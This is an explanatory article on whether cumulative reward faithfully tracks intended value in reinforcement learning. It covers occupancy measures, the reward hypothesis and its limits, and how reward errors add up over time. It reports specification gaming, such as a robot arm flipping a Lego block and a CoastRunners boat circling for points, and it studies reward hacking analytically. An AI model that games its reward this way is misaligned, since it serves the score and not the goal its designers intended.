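# Whether cumulative reward is a faithful proxy for intended value in reinforcement learning

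## Reward, return and intended value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robot arms and traffic control, and AI companies use a version of it to tune large language models.

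Designers rarely care about the reward itself. Someone who wants a clean office might give a robot one point for each empty can it brings in, which assumes that behaviour earning more points is also behaviour the designer would judge better. Practitioners make this assumption nearly everywhere, mostly without stating it. Strong versions of it are almost never true of a hand-written reward. Much weaker versions are plausible, but they justify much less optimisation.

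### How rewards add up

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe an agent that, at each discrete time step, is in some state s (a description of its situation) and picks an action a. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future, so the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

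The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. In tasks with no natural end, this sum can be infinite. The standard remedy is to discount later rewards, which means to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later, and an endless stream of 1s adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, and later rewards count more as γ approaches 1.

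Chance enters through the environment and often through the policy too, so the quantity that training tries to raise is an expected return:

U(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E averages over everything that might happen when the agent follows π.

### Return as a weighted average

There is a second way to write the same quantity, and most of the theory of reward errors depends on it. Add up time by situation: how much of its time does the policy spend in state s taking action a, if later steps count for less? The answer is the policy's occupancy measure, which Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 3*, defines as

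μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor (1 − γ) makes μ sum to one over all state-action pairs, so μ(s, a) is a share of discounted time.

The link to return takes three steps. Write the reward at time t as a sum over all pairs (s, a), where each term is r(s, a) if the agent is in that pair at time t and zero otherwise. Then move the expectation inside the sum, which turns "is the agent in this pair?" into the probability that it is. Finally, collect all the terms that share the same r(s, a). What multiplies r(s, a) is the occupancy measure, apart from the constant factor:

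(1 − γ) U(π) = sum over all (s, a) of μ(s, a) × r(s, a)

So expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. A pair that takes up twice the share of time contributes twice as much to the total, whenever in the episode it occurs. (Return is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because a change of action in one state also changes which states come later.)

Sutton and Barto give the example of a can-collecting robot with two states, high charge and low charge. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on low charge it can also recharge. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that waiting for one step brings in 1 can on average and doesn't change the charge. Searching on high charge brings in 2 cans and has a 50% chance of running the battery down to low. Recharging brings in nothing. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the robot starts on high charge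 and follows the policy "search when high, recharge when low".

This robot reaches low charge only by searching on high charge, and half of those searches end there. Low charge arrives one step later, so it is discounted by γ = 0.9, and the robot's share of time on low charge is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times its share on high charge. Since the shares sum to one, they are 0.31 for low charge and 0.69 for high. The weighted average reward is 0.69 × 2 + 0.31 × 0 = 1.38, and dividing by 1 − γ gives a return of 13.8, compared with 10 for a robot that always waits.

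### Proxy reward, true reward and intended value

The algebra holds for any reward function r, good or bad. The reward function the agent trains on is the proxy reward, and its expected sum is the proxy return, U. A designer may write the proxy reward by hand or fit it to data, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements of a system's outputs.

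*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a proxy reward failed to capture the intended task. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

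The flipped block could be recognised as a failure without a better formula. That is a judgement about intended value, V, which is how good a policy is by the designer's own standard, whether or not anyone has written that standard down. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) models such a standard formally, treating a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and over gambles between histories. In the case the paper calls "objective goals", the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe things that the agent cannot. On this account, the designer's standard comes before any reward function and might depend on facts that never reach the agent's sensors.

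The true reward is a reward function whose return equals the intended value, where such a function exists. Much of the literature assumes that one does. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for instance, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give every state an observed reward and a true reward, and measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy. The assumption is convenient because U and V are then both weighted averages under the same occupancy measure, so one can subtract one from the other. But it may not hold, because a designer can have perfectly clear preferences that no step-by-step reward adds up to.

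Designers can easily mistake an improved proxy for the true reward. Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller specification of the Lego task would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A reward with those conditions would rule out flipping the red block, but it would still not limit how roughly the arm may handle the blocks, which the designer might also care about. The textbook term "value" adds to the confusion because it normally means expected return in reinforcement learning, so a policy can have a very high value and still be worthless to the person who commissioned it.

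The points above concern how a reward function orders behaviour. Whether a trained agent comes to pursue reward is a separate question. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in general it will not make reward its main goal, at least under model-free policy-gradient training, where the algorithm adjusts the policy directly and builds no model of the environment. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the agent may end up with other aims, such as putting trash away. Even if he is entirely right, the reward function in the Lego example still favoured turning the block upside down.

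### Five versions of the assumption

Sutton and Barto say it is critical that rewards "truly indicate what we want accomplished". Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even when that loses the game. The advice is sound, but it doesn't specify how closely rewards must match what the designer wants. The five definitions below make the requirement precise, in order from roughly the most demanding to the least.

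1. The proxy return equals the intended value, for every policy.
2. Ranking all policies by proxy return gives the same order as ranking them by intended value.
3. The policy with the highest proxy return also has the highest intended value.
4. On ordinary behaviour, the proxy correlates with what the designer wants.
5. On ordinary behaviour, the proxy return overstates the intended value by no more than a bounded amount on average.

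Choosing between policies requires only that return rank them in the same order as intended value, so the two need not be equal. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every return and leaves the order unchanged. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) accordingly calls two reward functions equivalent on a set of policies when both put the set in the same order. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the order in a task that never ends, since every return rises by c/(1 − γ), but it can change the order in a task that ends. If an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for each step before escape, adding 2 to each of those rewards means it gains a point for every step it stays inside.

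Sharing a best policy is an even weaker condition, and the can-collecting robot shows how much weaker. Suppose a search on low charge has a 50% chance of draining the battery. If the battery drains, the robot finds no cans on that step and a person has to rescue and recharge it. Otherwise, the search brings in the usual 2 cans and the charge stays low. The true reward for each rescue is −3, as in Sutton and Barto. One designer sets the penalty too low, at 1, and another forgets it.

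| Policy | Share of time on low charge | Return, no rescue penalty | Return, penalty of 1 | Return, penalty of 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Search when high, recharge when low | 0.31 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Always search | 0.45 | 15.5 | 13.25 | 8.75 |

With a penalty of 1, the policy with the highest proxy return is the intended one, but constant searching ranks second when it should rank last. This error matters because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning often converges on a suboptimal policy. A designer who knows only that the optimal policy is the intended one therefore knows little about the policy that training will produce. With no penalty, the policy with the highest proxy return is the worst of the three.

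The remaining two versions cover only ordinary behaviour, not every policy. Ordinary behaviour here means some base distribution D, such as human demonstrations or the outputs of a model before tuning. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers create proxies by imagining typical behaviour and writing a reward that captures the goal there. In their traffic simulator, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive as they usually do. Laidlaw and colleagues require a positive correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, weighted by its occupancy measure. A reward model fitted to a base policy's behaviour should also meet this requirement, provided it generalises well to more behaviour of the same kind.

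A proxy reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still lead to a bad policy when it is maximised. Suppose the robot's base policy is to search when its charge is high and, when its charge is low, to recharge 90 per cent of the time and search 10 per cent of the time. Under that policy, the reward with no rescue penalty has a correlation of about 0.96 with the true reward. Yet the policy that maximises this proxy earns a true return of 8.75, compared with 13.4 for the base policy. The proxy is wrong about one combination of state and action, which takes up 3 per cent of the base policy's time but 45 per cent of the optimised policy's.

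Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in intended value below what the base policy achieves, when training optimises a correlated proxy. Most authors use the term more loosely, along with "specification gaming", for behaviour that raises the proxy return while lowering the intended value or leaving it low. Examples include the Lego block and a racing-game boat that circled for points and lost every race. The wider pattern is known as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target. Everitt and colleagues interpret the law mildly for reinforcement learning, saying that cumulative reward measures success well as long as the agent does not optimise it too hard.

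Bounded overstatement limits the hidden cost C, which is the amount U − V by which the proxy return exceeds the intended value, where that is positive. It places no condition on order or correlation. The robot's base policy has a hidden cost of about 0.5, while constant searching has one of 6.75. A bound of 0.5 therefore holds for ordinary behaviour but does not limit the hidden cost of other policies. Some work on robust decision-making requires the error to be small in every state, but Everitt and colleagues observe that all of their motivating examples violate such a condition, and Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

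Each of the first three versions in the list implies the next, but the order is not strict after that. Correlation does not imply a small overstatement, because multiplying the proxy by a thousand increases the gap without changing the correlation. A small overstatement does not imply correlation either, because a reward of zero everywhere never overstates a positive value but provides no guidance.

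Which version a designer needs depends on how they use the reward. Plain maximisation requires at least that the reward and intended value share the same best policy. If training may stop short of that policy, the two must also rank policies in nearly the same order. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the two are correlated, and derive a guarantee for training that penalises departures from the base policy. Quantilization, which picks at random from the higher-scoring part of ordinary behaviour, can limit expected harm with only the bound on average overstatement, but that bound alone gives no reason to expect any benefit.

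## When a goal can be written as a sum of rewards

Changing the numbers can fix many faulty rewards, but not when the designer's preferences can't be expressed as a sum of rewards. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, pursuing any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. They prove that a reward can represent a goal exactly if and only if the preferences behind the goal meet five conditions, so the hypothesis holds only if the preferences behind every goal meet those conditions.

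### The five conditions

Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty. They concern gambles between histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some point. For any gambles A, B and C:

- Completeness: the designer prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent. Having no opinion at all breaks the condition.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
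- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a coin flip between A and C is at least as good as the same flip between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some weighting of the coin makes a flip between A and C exactly as good as B.

Transitivity is hard to give up because a goal with cyclic preferences doesn't determine which outcome to pursue. Independence and continuity are more contentious because they exclude goals that engineers write down.

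Suppose the office in the earlier example limits its can-collecting robot to an average of 0.5 rescues per shift. The robot collects 10 cans with no rescue under plan A, and 15 cans with one rescue under plan B. B breaks the limit, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot runs the plan or stays in its dock all day. Plan A then averages 5 cans and no rescues, while plan B averages 7.5 cans and 0.5 rescues. This reversal of the designer's preference, now for B because it is within the limit, violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that constrained problems, which maximise one reward subject to limits on the expected totals of others, can violate both independence and continuity.

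Continuity also fails for a designer who puts safety absolutely first. Let A be a shift with 15 cans, B a shift with 10, and C a shift in which the robot injures someone. Continuity requires that five extra cans make up for some small enough chance of injury, perhaps one in a billion. A designer who refuses every such trade has lexicographic preferences, comparing injuries first and using cans only to break ties. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) start from an older result that, without continuity, a vector of numbers compared in order of priority replaces the single number. They identify a simple condition under which no scalar reward fits and the designer needs a two-dimensional one. They also show that optimal policies for such vector rewards keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for scalar rewards, while optimal policies under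 constraints do not. It is less clear how many people hold lexicographic preferences, since anyone who lets a robot move around an office already accepts some tiny risk of injury for the sake of the cans.

A designer who accepts the four conditions can attach a number v(h) to every history h and rank gambles by their average v. The intended value V(π) is then the average of v(h) over the histories that policy π produces. For tasks without an end, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good from some length onwards. The designer can turn v into a reward by giving the agent, after each step, the amount by which that step changed v. These rewards add up to v of the whole history, so the reward hypothesis holds trivially. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues point out that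 a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. When the same step x, consisting of one observation and one action, is put before two histories A and B, the preference between "x then A" and "x then B" must be γ(x) times as strong as the preference between A and B. Here γ(x) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on x but not on A or B. Gambles can express strength of preference without any numbers. If γ(x) = 1, for example, it must not matter to the designer which of the two histories x delays, so the designer must be indifferent between a fair coin flip that gives "x then A" or B and one that gives "x then B" or A.

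In terms of v, the condition is

v(x then A) − v(x then B) = γ(x) × [v(A) − v(B)]

Moving the terms around shows that v(x then h) − γ(x) v(h) has the same value for every history h. Call that value r(x). Then

v(x then h) = r(x) + γ(x) v(h)

and applying the same equation to h, then to what remains of h, and so on, turns v into a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends on one step only. A reward of this kind is called Markov.

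The theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, so it does not quite give the textbook return. Requiring a fixed γ restricts the goal further. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had earlier found much the same structure for "memoryless" preferences, where the order of two possible futures stays the same whatever step comes before them. Such preferences give a reward per step and a multiplier on the future return, while a plain sum requires a stronger condition. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth condition, except that memorylessness also allows multipliers above 1.

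Memorylessness is the easier version to check against an actual goal. The goal of having exactly three cans violates it, because fetching another can is better than waiting when the robot has two cans but worse when it has three.

### A goal that no reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) fix an environment, including its states and discount factor, and ask which tasks a Markov reward can express there. A designer may specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each type, they find combinations of task and environment for which no Markov reward can express the task. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is acceptable.

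The proof is short for a small version of this task. A robot moves through a circular corridor of rooms and can go left or right from each one. The designer wants it to always move in the same direction, so only the policies "always left" and "always right" are acceptable. Suppose some reward makes both policies optimal, and let U*(s) be the highest return available from room s.

1. "Always left" earns U* from the starting room. It passes through every room, and it must earn U*(s) from each room s it reaches. Otherwise the robot could go left as far as s, do something better from there, and beat an optimal policy.
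2. Going left is therefore a best action in every room: r(s, left) + γ U*(next room on the left) = U*(s).
3. The same argument for "always right" makes going right a best action in every room as well.
4. Now let the robot pick its direction in each room in any way at all. No choice loses anything. After n steps, the discounted rewards so far plus γⁿ times U* of the current room still add up to U* of the starting room. Since γⁿ shrinks to zero, the whole return equals U* of the starting room.

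So every erratic policy is optimal too, and no reward function defined on rooms and actions makes only the consistent policies optimal. The argument holds only if both policies visit every room. In a straight corridor with walls at the ends, it doesn't apply to rooms that one of the policies never enters.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which the acceptable policies need not tie for first place but must all score higher than every unacceptable one. Rewards can express some more tasks under this standard, but still not consistency. With just two rooms, either direction leads to the other room, so a policy's return is a reward from the first room plus γ times a reward from the second, all multiplied by the same constant. The returns of "always left" and "always right" together include each of the four rewards once. So do the returns of the two erratic policies, which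 go left in one room and right in the other, so the two totals are equal. No choice of rewards can therefore make both consistent policies score higher than both erratic ones.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition, because whether the robot should choose left in the second room depends on what it did in the first. They are less troubled by another of Abel's counterexamples, in which the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so on Bowling and colleagues' account neither can be better than the other under any goal.

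Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are. Because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure (the discounted share of time in each state and action), "this policy beats that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. They used this to build a linear program that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, and ran it on 200 randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies don't much resemble people's goals, though, so these results mainly show that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived cases.

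The theorem shows only that some environments have tasks that no reward can express. Some later accounts overstate it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) presents it as holding in every finite environment, but in an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can express every set of acceptable policies.

If expressing a goal only means making one desired policy optimal, the problem nearly disappears. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can do this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But a designer who can write that reward already knows the policy and hardly needs reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly, since training may stop short of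 the best one.

### Several objectives, risk and what might have happened

By that standard, Skalse and Abate find three kinds of goals that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. The first is goals with several objectives, each with its own reward function. If a single reward ranks all policies as the designer does, some weighted sum of the separate rewards also gives that ranking. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express the goal of putting one objective strictly before another, maximising the worst-served objective, or maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

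Risk aversion is similarly hard to express as a sum of rewards. A designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference by applying a concave function f to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that for γ of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories alike must have the same return up to a positive scale and a constant. Therefore, for any of the standard risk-averse functions, no Markov reward has a return equal to f of the original return. If f is quadratic, for example, it includes the square of the total, which contains products of rewards from different steps, and a reward for a single step cannot supply these. Because the theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, such a reward could still exist in a particular environment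 where many of them cannot occur, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

The third family concerns what the agent could do, not only what it does. "You should always be able to return to the start state" is an example. If the designer knows the environment, they can write a suitable reward for it by penalising every state with no way back. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works across all environments, except for goals that do not really depend on what is possible. This matters because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer hasn't mapped.

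Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with a procrastinator. Each day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these totals:

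| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the best plan is again to play that day and start work the next, so the agent never works and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves more generally that no Markov reward can combine objectives with arbitrary discount factors while satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, staying consistent over time, and being indifferent wherever every objective is indifferent. The problem does not arise if the discount factors are equal.

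### Putting memory into the state

The usual reply is that these goals can be written as sums of rewards if the state includes the missing information. If the state of the robot that should fetch three cans includes a counter, the robot can earn a reward for each can until the counter reaches three. If the consistent robot's state includes its previous direction, it can earn 1 each time it repeats that direction. For risk aversion, the state can include the running total G, and the reward at each step can be f(new G) − f(old G), without further discounting. In each case, the reward is a version of the change in v, and the state includes just enough history to calculate it.

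That reply is right for goals that satisfy the first four conditions and fail only the fifth, but recording a whole history of length H takes a number of states that grows exponentially with H. A well-chosen summary needs far less memory. Pitis adds only one number per objective, a weight that shrinks at that objective's own discount rate. After one day of play, the procrastinator's weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, compared with 2.68 for one more day of play, so the agent starts working.

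Reward machines are a more general device of this sort. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and outputs a reward that depends on its state. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent receives a reward of 1 for arriving at a market with gold and 1.1 for arriving with platinum, so the machine has to record which metal the agent collected. Standard learning algorithms work again once the agent's state includes the machine's state. The original machines could output only fixed rewards, and the 2025 version extends them to noisy rewards.

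These repairs assume that the designer knows what the agent needs to remember. A designer who forgets that the number of cans matters will not add a counter. The agent must also be able to observe the added memory and learn what to do in each combination of old state and memory. In Pitis's repair, the weights at the first step also determine how the agent trades off its objectives from then on, even if people's preferences change later. He suggests letting the influence of earlier weights fade, which makes the agent somewhat less consistent over time.

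Adding memory to the state can't turn a goal into a sum of rewards if the goal violates independence or continuity, as some attitudes to risk do. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. Suppose the designer scores a plan by its average total minus three times the variance. The best plan is to take 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues answer that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem. An ordinary reward can then make this plan optimal, but it still can't reproduce the designer's ranking. The designer ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0, but ranks a fair coin flip between 1 and 0 below a certain 0, because the flip scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. This violates independence, and any summed reward that ranks 1 above 0 also ranks the flip above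 a certain 0.

Whether the reward hypothesis is true therefore depends on whether preferences like these count as goals. Bowling and colleagues presume that people can express their goals rationally, even if their behaviour is often irrational. Rationality is a defensible standard for what someone ought to want, but it is a weaker guide to what a designer actually wants, which could easily include a constraint on average rescues.

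### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To maximise its total, the agent might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and build a corporation. They acknowledge that people have many objectives but argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In their view, methods built for several objectives solve special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

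In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that vector rewards are more general than scalar ones, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. They also argue that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With any weights that add up to one, the weighted sum for (4, 4) is 4, while at least one of the other policies gets 5 or more. Maximising the sum therefore never selects (4, 4), even if the designer likes it best.

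This objection is weaker if the designer cares only about expected totals. Flipping a coin to choose between the first two policies, (10, 0) and (0, 10), gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than the compromise on both objectives. However, with equal weights, the coin flip scores the same as either policy alone, so the reward doesn't steer training towards the balanced option. The objection still applies if the designer wants both objectives served in every episode, because each flip leaves one of them with nothing.

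A single reward can account for both pain and hunger if hunger is part of the state, because food can then earn a larger reward when the animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues also discuss these drives, but conclude that no single signal could combine them because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for days. Their argument about changing priorities is stronger. An agent that learns separately about travel time, energy use and harm can adapt quickly when people change the weights, and can report which trade-off it made, because it keeps information that is lost when the three are combined into one number.

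Vamplew and colleagues raise a safety concern by comparing the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an extremely capable machine consumes everything to make paperclips. Even if Silver and colleagues are right that such a reward would produce intelligence, it would still be a bad reward for anyone who cares about things other than pebbles.

### How people judge short stretches of behaviour

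Fitting a reward to human judgements requires a model of how people judge. The usual method shows someone two short segments of a trajectory and asks which is better. The partial-return model assumes that the answer depends on the summed reward within each segment:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(second sum − first sum))

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes using a segment's regret instead, which is how far the segment falls short of the best available behaviour. In a deterministic task without discounting, regret is U*(start) minus the sum of the segment's rewards minus U*(end), where U* is again the highest return available from a state. The probability formula is otherwise the same, except that negative regret replaces the sum of rewards.

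The partial-return and regret models differ in a task where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments both start four steps from the goal, but in the first the agent takes two steps towards it, and in the second two steps away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second ends six steps from the goal, so its regret is −4 + 2 + 6 = 4, and the regret model predicts that about 98 per cent of answers favour the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar pair of segments with equal sums and expects human readers to favour the one with lower regret.

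The 2022 study collected human preferences between segments in a deterministic task, then compared how well the two models accounted for them and what reward functions each model led to. Regret fitted the judgements better than summed reward did. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a related model based on the change in expected return also fitted them better, and the better fit led to learned rewards that matched human preferences more closely. A deterministic task is a narrow test and doesn't show that people judge conversations or essays the same way.

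The result also isn't evidence against the reward hypothesis, because the regret model itself assumes an underlying reward. It does undermine the habit of treating a judgement about a segment as a judgement about the sum of its rewards. People seem to take into account where a segment leaves the agent and what else the agent could have done. For a similar reason, Pitis objects to basing the theory on preferences between trajectories, as Bowling and colleagues do. Pitis argues that people often consider what might have happened instead, so their preferences between trajectories may not satisfy independence. Summed reward remains the common choice in practice, largely because it is simpler to fit and much existing work builds on it.

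## How reward errors arise and add up over time

Even when a true reward exists, the designer's version of it is usually slightly wrong. The damage depends on how the errors at each step add up over an episode.

### The worst case for a small error

Let the proxy reward differ from the true reward by at most ε, in every state and for every action. An error t steps ahead counts γ^t, so for any policy the proxy return and the intended value differ by at most

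ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Now compare π*, the policy with the highest intended value, with π′, the policy with the highest proxy return.

1. V(π*) ≤ U(π*) + ε/(1 − γ), because the proxy can undervalue π* by no more than the total error.
2. U(π*) ≤ U(π′), because no policy has a higher proxy return than π′.
3. U(π′) ≤ V(π′) + ε/(1 − γ), because the proxy can overvalue π′ by no more than the total error.

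Chaining the three inequalities gives

V(π*) − V(π′) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

The designer loses at most 20ε by following the proxy when γ = 0.9, and 200ε when γ = 0.99. If training stops at a policy whose proxy return is δ below the maximum, the limit rises by δ.

A simple task reaches this limit. A robot can tidy or idle at every step, and the true reward is 0.2 for tidying and 0 for idling. The proxy reward is 0.1 for either, so it is never wrong by more than 0.1. But idling forever is among the best policies under the proxy, and it earns 0.2 less true reward than tidying at every step, a total discounted loss of 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99.

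Whether a loss of 20 is large depends on the total value available in the task. When good behaviour can earn up to 1 at every step, the best possible total grows from 10 to 100 as γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the loss is at most 2ε times that total. The loss can be more serious in tasks where the value comes once, such as reaching a destination or winning a game, but the error can recur at every step. A longer horizon then increases the total error without increasing the value.

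The bound is often far too pessimistic because it assumes the full error at every step. For the can-collecting robot whose designer forgot the rescue penalty, the proxy is too high by 1.5 on average when the robot searches on low charge, and correct otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 30, but the actual loss is about 5, partly because the robot spends only 45 per cent of its discounted time in the situation where the proxy is wrong. Averaging the error over the situations a policy visits therefore gives a better measure than taking the maximum, but the designer has to know which policy to average over. Sensor noise that averages zero whatever the robot does cancels in the expected return, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

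### A boat race

The best-known case of a small recurring reward outweighing a large single one comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

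In a simplified boat race, only finishing has intended value, and the boat can follow one of two plans. It can hit six targets worth 1 point each, one every 5 steps from step 5 to step 30, and then finish at step 40 for 10 points. Or it can circle, hitting a 1-point target every 5 steps until the episode ends.

| Setting | Finishing | Circling |
|---|---|---|
| No discount, 60 steps | 16 | 12 |
| No discount, 80 steps | 16 | 16 |
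| No discount, 200 steps | 16 | 40 |
| γ = 0.95, no time limit | 3.97 | 3.42 |
| γ = 0.99, no time limit | 11.7 | 19.4 |

Without discounting, finishing earns 16 and circling earns H/5 over H steps, so circling earns more once H exceeds 80. A designer who tests the agent in 60-step episodes will see it finish and will have no reason to suspect that the reward is flawed.

The discounted rows are easier to understand from step 30 onwards, since both plans have earned the same reward until then. The prize is 10 steps away and worth 10γ¹⁰, while the endless series of targets is worth γ⁵/(1 − γ⁵). At γ = 0.95, the prize is worth 5.99 and the targets 3.42. At γ = 0.99, the prize is worth 9.04 and the targets 19.4. Finishing is worth more only if γ is between about 0.65 and 0.976. Below that range, the agent discounts future reward so heavily that one more target in 5 steps is worth more than a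 prize ten times as large in 10.

Whether the proxy is faithful, in the sense of sharing a best policy with the true reward, therefore depends on two settings that designers often treat as technical details. The worst-case bound is too loose to help here. Because the proxy is wrong by 1 at each target, the bound allows a loss of 40 at γ = 0.95 and 200 at γ = 0.99, but finishing is worth only 1.29 and 6.69, respectively, under the true reward. The actual loss is zero in one case and the full value of finishing in the other.

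Both obvious repairs have drawbacks. Lowering γ to 0.95 stops the circling but shrinks any reward 100 steps ahead to 0.6 per cent of its value, including rewards the designer might want the agent to pursue. Raising the prize above about 21.5 works at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, however, the prize has to exceed H/5 − 6, so a prize large enough for one time limit can be too small for a longer one.

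### Which discount is the right one?

If the discount factor can change which policy is best, it is as much a part of the goal as the reward is. But Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nobody has established a fixed discount factor as a suitable general model of human preferences, even if it works well for games and other well-defined tasks.

Designers often choose the discount factor γ because it makes learning easier. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats a car journey as an undiscounted task because it ends, but notes that nearly all the driving papers it reviewed discount rewards during training to help deep learning algorithms learn. The agent then maximises a different sum from the one that describes the task, which may be harmless but needs to be checked.

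*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the choice of γ matters in a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

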